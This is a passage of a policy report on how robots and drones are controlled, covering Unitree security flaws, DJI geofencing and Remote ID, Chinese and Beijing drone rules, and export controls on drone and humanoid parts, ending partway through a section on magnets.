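In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw they called UniPwn. It lay in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi, and it let an attacker within radio range take complete control of the robot's computer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), UniPwn affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, and was apparently the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The models shared the flaw because their built-in software descends from the same code.

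The researchers also warned that the attack could spread automatically, with each infected robot finding and taking over other Unitree robots nearby. This is a small version of the mass hijacking that worried the RAND researchers. The danger would also depend on who owned the robots. BeyondMachines reports that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing Unitree machines for armed sieges and building searches.

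Unitree was slow to respond. According to the disclosure timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the researchers first contacted the company on 14 May 2025, and Unitree told them in July that a fix might take years. They published on 20 September. Nine days later, after press coverage, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

The second study examined the data that the G1 sends to its maker. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) partly broke the robot's encryption and analyzed its network traffic. They found that it sent sensor and software data to two outside servers every 300 seconds without telling the operator, which they argue violates European data protection law. A longer study from the same project, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), places the servers in China's network infrastructure and reports that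 the robot connects to them within seconds of startup. The program that handles updates also receives commands over the internet.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also installed an AI agent on the G1 and had it probe Unitree's cloud systems and prepare an attack on them, to show that a humanoid could be used to hack other systems. This experiment is less worrying than the data transmission, because an attacker could run the same agent on a laptop. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and developed the agent, so the company would benefit commercially if robots carried such agents for defence, as the paper recommends. The findings about network traffic are easier to trust, since other researchers with a G1 can check them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are also fairer to Unitree than their language about Trojan horses suggests, and call the G1's security design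 the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of a G1 EDU, one of which starts over Bluetooth. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree had already repaired a related weakness in how its servers checked who owned a robot. But nobody could confirm a software release that fixed the robots themselves.

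### The same connection as safeguard and weakness

Unitree can fix software on its own servers in an afternoon, and the fix applies to every robot that connects to them. To fix software on the robots themselves, Unitree has to write an update for each model and get owners to install it.

An earlier incident shows how strong server-side control can be. Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an online remote-access service run by another company. Outsiders obtained the management key and could then operate customers' robots and watch their video, as Unitree admitted in a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. Unitree changed the key and later closed the service, which cut off that route to every Go1 at once.

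Better engineering can reduce this danger but not remove it. Unitree could, for instance, require two separate approvals for any command to its whole fleet, or let robots accept safety updates without accepting live commands. A criminal, a dishonest employee or a government might still get control of the channel. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, which worries American officials.

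A hostile owner can avoid both the safeguard and the weakness by keeping the robot offline. It will still walk, and a G1 EDU will still run the owner's programs. Remote control by the maker therefore works best on honest owners' robots, which stay connected and receive updates. It is useful when a fault in the standard software makes thousands of robots unsafe, but it also exposes those owners to the risk of hijacking and a loss of privacy.

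### A promise not to arm robots

In October 2022 Unitree, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their robots or the software that controls them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. The signatories did not object to technologies that governments already used for defence and law enforcement.

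The promise covered the signatories' own conduct and may have had some effect there, since none of them is known to sell an armed version of its robots. It had far less effect on what other people did with the robots. In 2024 an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for under $10,000, using a body that appeared to be Unitree's. That May, Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that also resembled a Unitree model. Unitree denied selling to the military, but BeyondMachines reports that the Chinese army has deployed its robots. In 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of firms with ties to the Chinese military, a claim that Beijing rejects.

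Unitree's denial could be true, because an army can buy its robots through a distributor. This is the main weakness of the promise. A company that sells a few dozen robots a year can ask each customer how they will use them. But in May 2026 Unitree opened its first shop on a busy Beijing street, where visitors can try a G1 and order a robot on the spot or online, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026). The more robots it sells this way, the less often it will be able to review buyers seriously.

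New companies are a further problem. AgiBot, now the largest seller of humanoids by most counts, was founded in 2023, so it could not have signed the promise. A voluntary promise covers less of the market whenever a non-signatory gains market share, even if every signatory keeps it.

### Robots that anyone can build

Even if every company complied and sold only robots that no owner could unlock, people could still build their own. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the complete design of a small humanoid called Berkeley Humanoid Lite. It is about 0.8 metres tall, weighs about 16 kilograms and costs under $5,000 in parts. A builder can make the body and gearboxes on a desktop 3D printer and order the motors and electronics online. The researchers trained its walking software in simulation and then ran it on the real robot without further training.

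Robot arms are much cheaper. The AI company Hugging Face maintains LeRobot, a free software library that works with several open arm designs, including the small SO-101. The motors and printed parts for one SO-101 cost little more than $100. To teach the arm a task, such as putting a small object in a box, the owner moves a second arm by hand while the first copies it. The software trains a model on recordings of the movements, and after enough examples the arm can repeat the task alone.

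No manufacturer can put a lasting limit on these machines, because the builder has every file, no account links the robot to a company, and the parts have many other uses. No one can recall a design that thousands of people have copied.

But the robots that escape control this way are weak. An SO-101 lifts only light objects and is normally fixed to a table. Berkeley's humanoid is the height of a small child, and its printed gearboxes are less durable than metal ones. Building it takes weeks of work and some skill, whereas an R1 costs about the same and arrives assembled. So perfect compliance by the manufacturers would still help today, because a hostile owner would need more time and end up with a less capable robot. It would barely hinder anyone who could do enough harm with a small robot, perhaps by using it to carry something dangerous.

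How much regulators can achieve by controlling manufacturers depends on this gap between homemade and commercial robots, which will probably narrow. Better motors and models will help amateurs as well as companies. But commercial robots are also improving, and factories have an advantage in strength and reliability that a home 3D printer won't easily match. A lasting gap is more likely for heavy or fast robots than for small ones.

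### Are the big manufacturers a chokepoint?

In late 2026 there is a good case that humanoid makers are a chokepoint. The five largest, all Chinese, accounted for about 85 per cent of humanoid shipments in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint. Chinese customers bought about 78 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to IDC. The Chinese government therefore has authority over most of the makers and owners, and could set default limits for much of the world's supply with one regulation.

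In Farrell and Newman's terms, Beijing may have both kinds of power over a hub. It can order Unitree to refuse a customer, and if the traffic studies are right, it could demand the information that robots abroad send to China every five minutes. Washington has neither kind of power. It can keep new models out of the American market, as it has since July 2026, but Unitree now gets only about an eighth of its revenue there. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar told Chan that losing American sales would not materially slow China's humanoid development.

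It is less certain that the concentration will last. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot and Unitree's combined share of shipments fell from about 74 per cent in the first half of the year to 55 per cent in the third quarter. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, rose from 4 to almost 20 per cent over the same period. A few large orders can move the figures, so one quarter doesn't establish a trend, but new competitors clearly don't need decades to catch up. Unitree's joints also use simple gearboxes that many suppliers can make on common equipment, so a rival doesn't need the Japanese precision gears that look like a chokepoint for other robots.

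The consumer drone market offers some support for the opposite forecast, that one company will dominate. DJI, where Unitree's founder once worked, held roughly 70 per cent of that market in 2016 and 2017, after price cuts helped drive out several competitors. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Unitree to dominate its market in the same way. If they are right, regulators could have one main company to deal with, though it would still answer to the Chinese government first.

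Even then, a large market share would give Unitree little power over robots that no longer depend on it. This could change if the most useful software moved to Unitree's servers. Owners who relied on an online Unitree model would have to stay connected and keep their accounts in good standing. The company planned to invest 4.2 billion yuan from its share sale, nearly half of it in AI models and about a quarter in robot bodies, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). But for now, its best customers want a cheap body that can run their own software.

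## Civilian drones: flight limits, Remote ID and registration

Regulators have spent more than a decade dealing with consumer drones, which are cheap mobile robots. One Chinese company, DJI, has dominated the market for most of that time, and hobbyists share free software that can fly almost any aircraft they build. Governments and DJI have tried flight limits built into the drone, a radio signal that identifies it, registers of owners and, in Beijing, a ban on possession. In December 2025, the United States also barred new foreign-made models, but people could keep using the drones they already owned.

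### How a no-fly zone works

A geofence is a built-in limit that keeps a drone out of marked areas. DJI introduced one in 2013, and Fortune (2015) described how it worked:

1. The drone fixes its position from satellite signals.
2. Its software compares the position with a stored map of restricted zones, such as airports.
3. If the drone is in or near a zone, the app warns the pilot.
4. The software then stops the drone from entering the zone.

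A pilot who had permission to fly in a zone could apply to DJI for a licence, which unlocked the zone after someone reviewed the request. DJI in effect had a private licensing system, although no American law required one. The company says it acted because mass-produced drones were new and regulators needed time. It also had an interest in preventing a serious collision, which could have led to much harsher rules for the whole industry.

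A geofence needs a satellite signal, a current map and software that the owner has not altered. Maps are hardest to keep current for temporary zones, such as those around wildfires. On 9 January 2025 a small consumer drone hit a firefighting plane near Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Forest Service. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that geofencing failed to prevent the collision. DJI's decision to stop blocking flights took effect four days later, so the crash is evidence that the blocks were unreliable. It cannot show the effect of removing them, although DroneXL treats it as a test of that decision.

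### Why DJI replaced the blocks with warnings

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its American no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can override. It had made the same change in Britain and several European Union countries a year earlier. Pilots had to accept the new map in their app, so the change did not reach every drone at once.

DJI gave three main reasons. First, aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and had not made geofencing compulsory in the decade since DJI introduced it. Second, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, could approve a flight near an airport instantly, but the pilot then had to wait for DJI to unlock the zone. Police and rescue teams faced the same wait. Third, DJI's map followed an international standard for airports and did not always match the FAA's.

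The first reason holds for the United States but not for China, where DJI is based. In 2023, China's State Council and Central Military Commission issued a national drone regulation, the *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例*. It defines the classes that cover most consumer drones partly by whether the drones can stay within set limits using electronic fences or similar technology, and it requires pilots to keep the fence data up to date.

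Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* points out that DJI removed its geofencing while Congress was considering a ban on its new drones. DJI denies any political motive. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a field study by a group of universities for the FAA, warned that the change could lead to more flights over airports and other protected sites. Experts cited in The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* want the FAA to consider requiring every manufacturer to install geofencing.

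DJI's complaint about delays is convincing, because people with permission to fly waited longest. But an automatic link between FAA approvals and DJI's unlocking system could have solved that problem without removing the blocks. DJI also says there was no evidence of increased risk after the European change, but it published no figures with that claim. DJI ended the most widely used physical limit on American drones on its own, and no regulator had the power to stop it.

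### Remote ID and the owner register

The FAA relies instead on Remote ID, a radio signal that works rather like a number plate. About once a second, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts:

- a serial number or a temporary identifier;
- its position, altitude and speed;
- the position of the pilot's controller;
- the time, and whether there is an emergency.

Owners of older or home-built drones can attach a broadcast module, which transmits the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. They can also fly without Remote ID at sites the FAA has approved for this, often at model-aircraft clubs.

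The Remote ID signal travels over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone and app can read it. It does not contain the owner's name, which the FAA keeps in a register, so police must go through the FAA to match the identifier to the owner. Remote ID can therefore lead an officer to a pilot who is still there, but after the pilot has left, the officer needs an accurate register entry to identify them.

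Americans must register any drone weighing 250 grams or more, and any lighter drone they use for business. These drones also need Remote ID. The registration rule began in December 2015. A court struck it down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. Most pilots had to comply with Remote ID from 16 September 2023, but the FAA gave those who could not equip their drones in time until 16 March 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

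### How many owners comply

A year after that extension ended, fewer than half of US drone registrations listed Remote ID equipment. FAA figures that ASSURE obtained in April 2025 show it on 50 per cent of commercial registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31 per cent of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169).

These shares come from the register, so *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) is not quite right to describe them as the shares of drones that were actually broadcasting. One recreational registration can cover several drones, and old machines may stay listed after their owners stop flying them. The share of flights with a working signal could be higher. It could also be lower, because owners who ignore Remote ID may not register either.

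Some owners probably do not know that they are breaking the rules. Rupprecht Law, an American law firm, examined registrations for drones from DJI and three other makers and found that 4,612 aircraft, or 62 per cent of its sample, appeared not to comply. Owners whose drones had no approved built-in system almost never reported an add-on module. The sample cannot represent all DJI owners, because it contains only about 7,500 aircraft. Manufacturers also make mistakes. Over 30 days, SkySafe, which sells drone detection, found that 43 per cent of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID used an identifier in the wrong format.

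ASSURE's researchers tested the Remote ID signal with sensors at sites including Indianapolis and Daytona Beach, and recorded more than 6,000 flights, mostly between November 2023 and November 2024. The sensors worked reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten miles. One sensor therefore reliably covers about three square miles, so a city of 300 square miles would need at least 95. Most flights lasted less than 35 minutes, which gives police little time to reach the pilot.

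When Remote ID works, it can be very informative. One of ASSURE's maps, of the area around a federal prison and a county jail in Terre Haute, Indiana, marks a fast-food restaurant as the starting point of a flight. But the sensors could record only drones that were broadcasting, so a smuggler who had switched the signal off would not appear on the map. The study therefore measures the behaviour of people who at least partly comply.

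### What police and the FAA do with the signal

In 2024 many police forces could not use Remote ID. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, contacted tribal, state and local police for its report *Drones* (2024) and found that they knew little about Remote ID. The FAA had few resources to help them. Later that year, Fox News reported that local police still could not search the owner register themselves.

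A drone pilot who breaks the rules is very unlikely to be fined. The FAA reports fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025, although the maximum is $75,000 per violation. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. In the first half of 2026 alone, the FAA received 921 reports of drones near airports. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the fines also cover flights away from airports and many sightings cannot be confirmed.

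According to DroneXL, none of the fined operators had registered their drone or held the required certificate. Investigators must have found them through other evidence, such as witnesses, video or the pilot's location, because looking up a serial number in the owner register would not have identified them. The register is most useful for tracing owners who register their drones and then break another rule.

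Early in 2026 the FAA began to favour legal action in cases it would often have settled through education before, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*. In April the FAA launched a programme that offers first offenders a smaller penalty if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal. Faster penalties may deter careless pilots, but only if someone identifies the offenders.

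### Aircraft outside the system

A hobbyist in the United States can legally fly a drone that weighs less than 250 grams without registering it or broadcasting Remote ID, and DJI sells popular camera drones just under that weight. These drones can't carry much, but they can film a private place or get in the way of a helicopter.

Home-built drones are harder to regulate. The FAA exempts their builders from the design rules that apply to manufacturers, but requires the pilot to attach a Remote ID module or fly only at an approved site. Many builders use ArduPilot or PX4, two free autopilot programs whose code anyone can read and change. Both can work with Remote ID equipment, but the builder decides whether to install it and whether to include a geofence. No company can add a geofence later against the builder's wishes.

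Owners can also get around the controls on commercial drones. In China, some use widely available tools to make their drones ignore no-fly zones or fly faster, according to Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025). Others buy fake flight approvals online.

### China requires registration before take-off

In April 2017, four drones near Chengdu's airport forced 58 flights to divert and delayed more than 10,000 passengers, according to China Daily's *无人机实名注册(wúrénjī shímíng zhùcè)* (2017). Starting in June, China's aviation authority required owners to register drones of 250 grams or more under their real names.

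China's national regulation, which took effect on 1 January 2024, extended the registration requirement to owners of civilian drones in general. It also requires even the smallest class of drone to broadcast its identity, which the American rule does not. The fine for flying an unregistered drone is ordinarily at most 200 yuan (about $30), but rises to between 2,000 and 20,000 yuan in serious cases. These fines are small by American standards, but China's system is stricter, mainly because it makes registration a condition of flying.

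DJI built that condition into its products. DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024) tells developers that a drone bought and activated after the regulation took effect will not take off normally in mainland China until its registration reaches the aircraft. Since 1 May 2026 a national standard has required this kind of check from every manufacturer. In one of the two methods described in SAMR's *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025), issued by China's market regulator:

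1. The owner registers the drone with the state.
2. The owner starts activation on the drone or its controller.
3. The drone contacts the manufacturer's server, which asks the state register about its status.
4. The register replies "normal", "cancelled" or "no record".
5. The manufacturer activates the drone only if the answer is "normal".

In the other method, the drone contacts the state register directly.

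A second standard requires drones to report their position and status throughout each flight. According to Sixth Tone, a drone must not take off if its identification system fails, and must hover, return or land if the system fails in the air. It must also keep at least 120 hours of identification data that the owner can't delete. Manufacturers have 12 months to retrofit existing models.

These rules require every manufacturer to enforce the check, so it no longer depends on DJI's goodwill. The standard also covers products sold as "toys" or "model aircraft" if they perform like drones, but it exempts model aircraft that cannot hold their altitude and position automatically. A skilled pilot can therefore build and fly such an aircraft without activating it, although the national regulation generally confines model aircraft to designated airspace. The standard does cover a home-built drone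 with an autopilot, but there is no manufacturer's server to block it from flying before activation.

Evidence on whether the Chinese system works is mixed. Sixth Tone reports that registered drones nearly doubled in a year, to more than 2.1 million by the end of 2024. Owners have a strong reason to register a drone that won't fly otherwise, but sales were also rising, which may explain some of the increase. The authorities say that illegal flights also surged, despite registration. The activation standard has been in force for only seven months, so its effect on illegal flights is still unclear.

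### Beijing's ban on possession

Beijing has gone much further than the rest of China, in three steps:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The whole city becomes restricted airspace, so every flight needs approval |
| 1 May 2026 | Sales and rentals end; owners must verify their drones with the police |
| 15 November 2026 | Possessing or storing a drone, or bringing one into the city, becomes illegal, with exceptions |

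Beijing Municipal Government's *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025) set out the first rule, which made the whole region a no-drone zone. The city's ban on drone sales also limited storage inside the Sixth Ring Road to three drones or ten main components at one place, according to Caixin (2026). Owners could keep their registered drones, so the sales ban did not remove the drones people already had. In September lawmakers voted to ban possession as well.

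The city then had to deal with drones people had bought legally. It offered subsidies of 100 to 3,000 yuan (about $15 to $450) on top of the resale price, and free postage to addresses outside Beijing, according to China Daily's *Beijing tightens citywide drone restrictions* (2026). Organisations can still fly drones for purposes such as rescue, research and manufacturing.

A possession ban makes enforcement easier in one respect, because police no longer have to catch a pilot in the act. Keeping a drone in a flat or a car boot is already an offence, so they can act before an attack, which Remote ID does not help them do. But the ban also takes drones away from every hobbyist and photographer in an area half the size of Belgium. Shanghai, by contrast, has opened about 46 per cent of its urban area to flights without prior approval, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's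 *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026).

Three weeks of enforcement is too short a period to tell whether Beijing is safer. The best-known incident before the vote, in which a small plane with a pilot on board hit the city's tallest skyscraper in June, isn't good evidence for the ban either, because a ban on drones would not have stopped it. The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026) links the ban to fears about airspace safety after that crash.

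### Did incidents fall?

American airports have the longest record of drone sightings. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) gives monthly averages for sightings by pilots in 2016 and 2017. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports recent FAA counts, and Airspace Watch (2026), a weaker source, gives one for early 2025.

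| Period | Sightings a month | DJI's limits in the US | Remote ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 147 | Blocks | No |
| January to September 2017 | 188 | Blocks | No |
| January to March 2025 | 137 | Warnings from 13 January | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | 206 | Warnings | Yes |
| January to March 2026 | 107 | Warnings | Yes |
| April to June 2026 | 200 | Warnings | Yes |

The near doubling of sightings in Magill's headline is mostly seasonal, because people fly drones more in warm weather. Year on year, sightings fell by 22 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and by 3 per cent in the second.

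Airspace Watch reports about 25 per cent more sightings in the first quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, which implies roughly 110 a month in early 2024. The monthly figure rose to 137 as DJI removed its flight blocks and returned to 107 a year later. If removing the blocks had caused a large and lasting increase, sightings should have stayed high in early 2026. Public alarm about drones over New Jersey in late 2024 may explain some of the temporary rise, since people who are looking for drones report more of them.

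This is only weak evidence in DJI's favour. The counts depend on what pilots notice and report, and some of the objects may not be drones. NASA gives a similar warning about its own voluntary incident reports, which it values more for their descriptions than their statistics. Tougher enforcement or other changes could also have hidden an effect. As for Remote ID, sightings in spring 2025 were above the 2017 average, but many more drones were probably in use by then, so the rate per drone may have fallen.

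Dedrone, which sells drone detection, counted more than 12,600 violations of no-fly zones around American public events in 2024, 8 per cent more than in 2023, according to Commercial UAV News. That increase came before DJI removed its American blocks, so the removal can't have caused it. Dedrone's figures for early 2025 were higher still, but a company that installs more sensors will detect more drones even if the number of flights stays the same.

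ASSURE's sensors recorded drones near jails and prisons in Indiana and Florida while DJI's blocks were still active. These drones may not have been delivering contraband, and ASSURE does not show whether flights near prisons rose or fell over time. For a useful comparison, the same prisons would need to count drones with the same equipment before and after a rule changed, including drones that do not broadcast.

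### Careless and determined owners

The evidence is better on which owners a control can reach than on how many incidents it prevents:

| Control | Careless owner | Determined owner | Role of the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's former blocks | Stopped flights into zones on the map | Could alter the drone or use another | Depended entirely on DJI |
| DJI's warnings | Inform the pilot | Can ignore them | Still DJI's choice in the US |
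| US registration and Remote ID | Make the owner traceable if someone receives the signal | Can stay unregistered and silent | Law requires makers to build in Remote ID |
| Chinese activation | Prevents flight before registration | Can modify a drone or build one | Law requires makers to check |
| Beijing's possession ban | Removes the drone | Risks arrest before flying | Little, apart from ending sales |

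A legal duty on manufacturers is more dependable than a voluntary limit, because a company can't withdraw it when customers complain. But it covers only drones that manufacturers sell and owners leave unmodified, and their share of all drones may be shrinking. Dedrone (2025) reports that its sensors in Europe, the Middle East and Asia detected 4.3 times as many home-built drones in 2025 as a year earlier. Axon, which owns Dedrone, reports that DJI's share of those sensors' detections fell from 95 to 83 per cent over the same period. Dedrone profits from concern about such drones, and its customers may be in unusually dangerous places, so the figures can't describe ordinary ownership. They do suggest that the people of most interest to security services are relying less on DJI, the one company that could once block their flights.

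To counter these people, governments need to detect the aircraft itself and stop it near its target, which is difficult. Civilian jammers usually work only within about 3,000 metres, according to an aviation security specialist interviewed by Sixth Tone, and nets or lasers are impractical over a crowded city. A walking robot on a pavement would be harder to pick out than a drone above an airport, because it would not look out of place once people were used to seeing robots there.

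## Export controls on drone parts and robot parts

No manufacturer can build limits into a home-built drone, but its builder still has to buy motors, cameras and circuit boards. A government that can't control the finished machine might therefore try to control its parts. The war in Ukraine is the largest test of that idea so far. Both armies use hundreds of thousands of small drones a month, mostly built from Chinese commercial parts. China has restricted exports of drones and their parts since 2023.

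### What China restricted

Many of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, usually into the target. Some cost less than $500. A builder fixes four motors to a frame and adds a battery, a camera, radio equipment and a flight controller, the circuit board that turns the pilot's commands into instructions for the motors. Ukraine had about seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 by 2024, according to *Building the Arsenal*, an October 2025 report the Snake Island Institute wrote with Ukraine's defence industry council.

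DJI stopped direct sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. In September 2023 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for higher-performance drones and for items such as engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. According to Snake Island, a further round of controls on 1 September 2024 covered flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, and effectively cut off Ukraine's direct supply.

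The official control list is narrower than that account suggests. According to a Chinese compliance analysis translated in *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything* (chinatechbite, 2026), the list covers engines only if they exceed 16 kilowatts, about the output of a small motorcycle. It covers dedicated communication equipment only if the equipment reaches more than 50 kilometres or lets one station control more than ten aircraft. Ordinary batteries, low-power motors and standard cameras usually fall outside the list.

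Part of the explanation may be that Chinese export restrictions also depend on the customer. Exporters need a licence even for unlisted goods if they know the goods may endanger national security, and a 2024 rule forbids them to export unlisted drones for military use. A seller may therefore refuse to sell a Ukrainian arms maker a motor that it would sell to a hobbyist in Madrid. Snake Island adds that the 2024 restrictions were especially disruptive because they limited shipments by parcel post.

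In 2026 China targeted American buyers. In June it placed ten US organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, on its export control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). In August it began a strict case-by-case review of all listed drone items bound for the United States (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026). McNabb expects slower deliveries rather than immediate shortages (*China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, 2026).

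### Higher prices and longer waits

Some flight-controller parts had tripled in price by February 2024. DroneXL (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that Chinese drone parts in general had doubled in price and that small exporters found licences hard to get. American tariffs and wartime demand also pushed prices up, so the controls can't explain all of the increase.

Snake Island questioned 30 Ukrainian manufacturers. Twelve reported delays from China and seven reported trouble with customs or logistics. Many firms now buy through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, estimated that this route added only 1 to 2 per cent to the price, but said the lost time was a bigger problem.

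Customs data probably understate how many of Ukraine's imported drone parts are Chinese, since many recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. Snake Island's survey supports that suspicion, as 29 of the 30 manufacturers were still buying Chinese parts in 2025. The recorded share of parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), puts the share at 28 per cent for the first eight months of 2026. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) reports that Kyiv won an exemption from European Union rules in August 2026 so that it could keep buying Chinese parts.

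Local production has changed more than the trade routes have. Ukraine had no drone-motor manufacturer in 2023. A start-up called Motor-G began mass production in December 2024 and was making nearly 100,000 motors a month by autumn 2025. Vyriy once got nearly 90 per cent of its components from China, but Babenko says 70 to 80 per cent are now made in Ukraine.

Those figures don't account for dependence on imported materials and subcomponents. Motor-G imports its magnets and copper wire, largely from China. Ukrainian firms design thermal cameras that compete with Chinese ones on price, but they can't make the sensors or lenses. Even the cheap chip that displays speed and battery level on the pilot's video comes only from China. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian defence company, told the Associated Press that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as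 much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount.

The controls may have slowed the growth in drone production, but they didn't stop it. Ukraine made an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and was making up to 200,000 FPV drones a month by 2025. The value of its imported parts rose almost eightfold in 2024, the year China tightened its rules on ordinary components. Snake Island has a reason to stress the danger of depending on China, because it wants Western governments to invest in Ukrainian factories, but its own figures show output rising through every round of controls.

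### Russia's supplies, and a European chip

China's restrictions on military use officially apply to Russia too, and had some effect there at first. In September 2023 Russian traders complained of shortages, according to a Kommersant report cited in Charter 97's *China Has Cut Off Drone Supplies To Russia*. Since then Russian buyers have used their greater spending power. Yakovenko was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese factory, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russians bought the factory. Snake Island also cites reports that Chinese firms sent at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian companies for drone production in 2023 and 2024.

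For *Gone fishing* (2026), a joint investigation with the news site The Insider, Nordsint posed as a Russian client and told sellers that the parts were for military use. It found a network of Chinese companies still willing to sell controlled components. Offers are weaker evidence than deliveries, but The Insider also examined the companies' customs records.

These leaks may reflect China's priorities more than the limits of export controls. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, finds that controls on Ukraine have tightened while the flow of components to Russia has grown, although China's foreign ministry describes its approach as "prudent and responsible". A government that wanted to stop both sides equally might prevent more of the leaks.

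Western governments have restricted chip exports to Russia since 2022, but Ukraine's defence ministry still found an STM32 processor in the flight controller of a Russian Molniya drone (Tollast, 2025, *Drones: Decoupling Supply Chains from China*). The European company STMicroelectronics designs these processors, which are also used in a wide range of civilian products. Identifying the processor in one drone doesn't show how many such chips reach Russia or by what route, but it does show that a tighter ban could achieve little. STMicroelectronics has moved some STM32 production to China, and the Chinese firm ArteryTek sells a comparable chip, so these processors are far less scarce than advanced AI chips.

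Honest companies also have difficulty tracing chips. In a 2024 US government survey that Tollast cites, 44 per cent of the companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories. If a rule depended on manufacturers knowing their suppliers, many would at first lack the information to comply.

### What a humanoid is made of

Export controls on parts might work better for humanoids than for small drones, because humanoids need more specialised parts. The most expensive parts are the actuators, which combine a motor, gears, sensors and electronics to move each joint. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and 50 in its hands. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Sensors account for 10 to 20 per cent, computing for 10 to 15 per cent, and the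 structure and the battery for 5 to 10 per cent each.

These shares are rough and may not fit the cheapest robots. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies in this market, puts the total cost of parts at $30,000 to $150,000, while Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated $8,976 for Unitree's G1.

| Part | Main suppliers | China's position | Substitutes | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave gears, the compact precision gears in many joints | A small group led by Japan's Harmonic Drive | Leaderdrive and other new suppliers | Cycloidal or simpler planetary gears | Mainly industrial robots and other precision machines |
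| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong push | A few specialists, including Sweden's SKF | Share not given | Ball screws, for lighter loads | A small market for heavy-duty machinery |
| Rare-earth magnets | Mostly Chinese firms | About 90% of processing | Ferrite magnets, which are far weaker | Cars, wind turbines, missiles |
| Battery cells | CATL, LG, Panasonic, Samsung and others | About 85% of capacity for electric cars | Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese cells | Cars and consumer electronics |
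| Six-axis force sensors | A few specialists, including ATI and OnRobot | Share not given | Estimates from motor current, which are less precise | Mostly other robots |

McKinsey expects bottlenecks in all of these parts except battery cells. It asks whether suppliers can keep up with demand, and some shortages will end once robot makers place orders large enough to justify new factories. One car-parts company became a major supplier of humanoid actuators in under two years. A government can use a bottleneck as a chokepoint to deny someone a part only if the shortage lasts even when other firms could make money by ending it.

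### Magnets as a weapon in a trade dispute

Magnets are the part a government has restricted. The motors in drones and humanoids use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which let a motor produce a lot of turning force for its weight. Some of these magnets also contain dysprosium or terbium, which help them keep their magnetic strength when hot.

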